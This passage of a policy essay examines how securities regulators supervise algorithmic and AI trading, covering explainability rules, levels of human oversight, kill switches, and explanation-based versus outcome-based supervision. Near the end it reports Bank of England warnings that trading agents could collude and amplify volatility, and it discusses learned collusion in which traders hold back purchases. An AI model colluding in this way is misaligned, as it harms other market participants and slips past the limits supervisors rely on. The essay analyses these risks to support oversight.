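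India has gone furthest towards requiring explanations. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, divided the algorithms available to small investors into "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden. Anyone who provides a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. In a consultation paper that June, SEBI proposed that firms using machine learning document their models' logic so that others can explain, trace and repeat the results.

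The 2025 classes are about secrecy more than complexity. A ten-symbol formula found by a search would count as a white box if its provider published it, even though nobody knows why it should make money. Hand-written code that its provider kept secret would be a black box, even if the provider understood it perfectly. The proposal on machine learning comes closer to addressing complexity, but a firm could make every result traceable and repeatable by saving its network's weights and inputs, and still have no short explanation of what the network does.

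The duty to register again would be a heavier burden, because a provider that ran a new search every night would need a new report every day.

### How much can a person supervise?

IOSCO, whose members are the world's securities regulators, published guidance for supervisors in May 2026. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) is neither binding nor prescriptive. It is mostly a set of questions and indicators for supervisors to use when they examine a firm. As Mondaq reports, it describes four levels of human involvement:

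| Level | When the system acts on its own output |
|---|---|
| Human in control | Never, because a person decides whether to use the output |
| Human in the loop | Only if a person approves |
| Human on the loop | Unless a person objects |
| Human out of the loop | Without any human involvement |

The level of human control over a trading algorithm depends on the decision. A manager may have to approve the algorithm's release, which puts a human in the loop for that decision. A supervisor watching a screen can switch it off, so a human is on the loop for the day's trading as a whole. But if the algorithm sends a hundred orders a second, nobody can object to any one of them in time, so the human is out of the loop for single orders. A firm's claim to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the firm also specifies the decision.

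IOSCO acknowledges in its guidance that people may trust a system too readily and may be unable to oversee some of what it does. Supervisors have limits too, since only a few of the authorities IOSCO surveyed monitor anything in real time and most don't yet use AI in their monitoring.

In draft guidance of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, said firms should adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, "or consider compensating controls", according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. In the final version in October, the FSB kept this choice and tied the intensity of human oversight partly to how explainable a system is, as InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports. It also told firms to set clear triggers for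 when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

The industry mainly worried that such advice might become rules. In its response to the draft, the trade association GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep to broad principles that don't depend on the technology.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has moved away from relying on human approval. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, considers AI agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. Firms were then using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly. She called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and asked whether firms could "observe and contain their resulting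 behaviours", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. A firm could answer that question without explaining how the agent works. A month earlier, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, had reported that executives at the Bank and the FSB put more weight on keeping overall accountability.

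The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out what makes agents herd. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that they are considering a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A switch that stopped everyone would be another trading halt, while one that stopped only the faulty traders would need a reliable way to identify them within seconds. RTS 6 would help with this because it requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm sent each order. But if those traders supply many of the market's bids, removing them could deepen the fall, as the withdrawal of buyers did in the Flash Crash.

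By November the warnings were stronger, though the Bank had announced no such switch. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting ones. Its summary links those incidents mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee looked at how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information.

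(In January a committee of MPs had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.)

### Explanations or outcomes?

These rules draw on two positions, although no regulator holds either in its pure form. The first is that a firm should deploy only trading algorithms it can explain. The second is that supervision should rest on limits, monitoring and results, regardless of how the algorithm works internally.

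Requiring an explanation makes somebody study the trader before it does any harm. For example, Dispoto and colleagues' two-input rule made it easy to see that their trader would run up large transaction costs. But the requirement would have let through many of the programs involved in well-known failures, such as the thermostat-like programs of 1987, the selling program of 2010 and Knight's router, because they were all easy to explain. It would also reward explanations that merely sound plausible, unless the regulator tests them against the trader's new behaviour.

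Limits and monitoring work on any trader, and a supervisor can check that they are in place. But each limit guards against a danger that somebody has already thought of, and a trader's results show damage only after it has happened.

Both have more difficulty with an adaptive trader that keeps within every limit while the market as a whole behaves badly. Business Standard's *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption* reports the International Monetary Fund's view that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors like Knight's than from many AI systems reacting to the same information at the same time.

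Suppose 200 firms each run a trader that may sell up to 10,000 shares a minute. All 200 traders have learned to cut their holdings when prices become volatile. One morning each sells 4,000 shares in the same minute. None has used even half its limit, but together they have sold 800,000 shares in a market that normally trades 100,000 a minute.

Every firm could have explained beforehand that its trader reduces risk in volatile markets. That is sensible for one firm, and a regulator might have approved the same explanation 200 times. Somebody could have seen the danger from the explanations only by collecting all of them, along with the amounts each trader was likely to sell.

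The limits would also have failed, since no trader broke one. A market-wide halt would have stopped the selling, but only once the price had fallen far enough. A supervisor could have done better by requiring all 200 firms to run their traders through the same volatile scenario, then adding up the resulting orders. This would not have required explaining any of the traders. The annual stress tests under RTS 6 don't serve this purpose, because each firm designs tests to suit its own business. Even a shared test would show only the first round of selling. To see the second round, the supervisor would have to run the traders together in one simulated market, and repeat the exercise as they learned.

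A market can also behave badly without triggering any limit or halt. Suppose two traders that could each buy 40 shares have learned to buy 30, as in the example of learned collusion, and prices are calm. Monitoring results doesn't help much either, because a supervisor sees the profits but doesn't know what they would have been under competition.

An explanation would be useful here if it showed whether punishment or a learning bias causes the collusion. "The trader avoids large orders because they move the price" is true and would satisfy most compliance officers, but it doesn't distinguish between the two. To find out, a supervisor would have to repeat Dou and colleagues' experiment with programs from competing firms, and none of the rules above provides for that.
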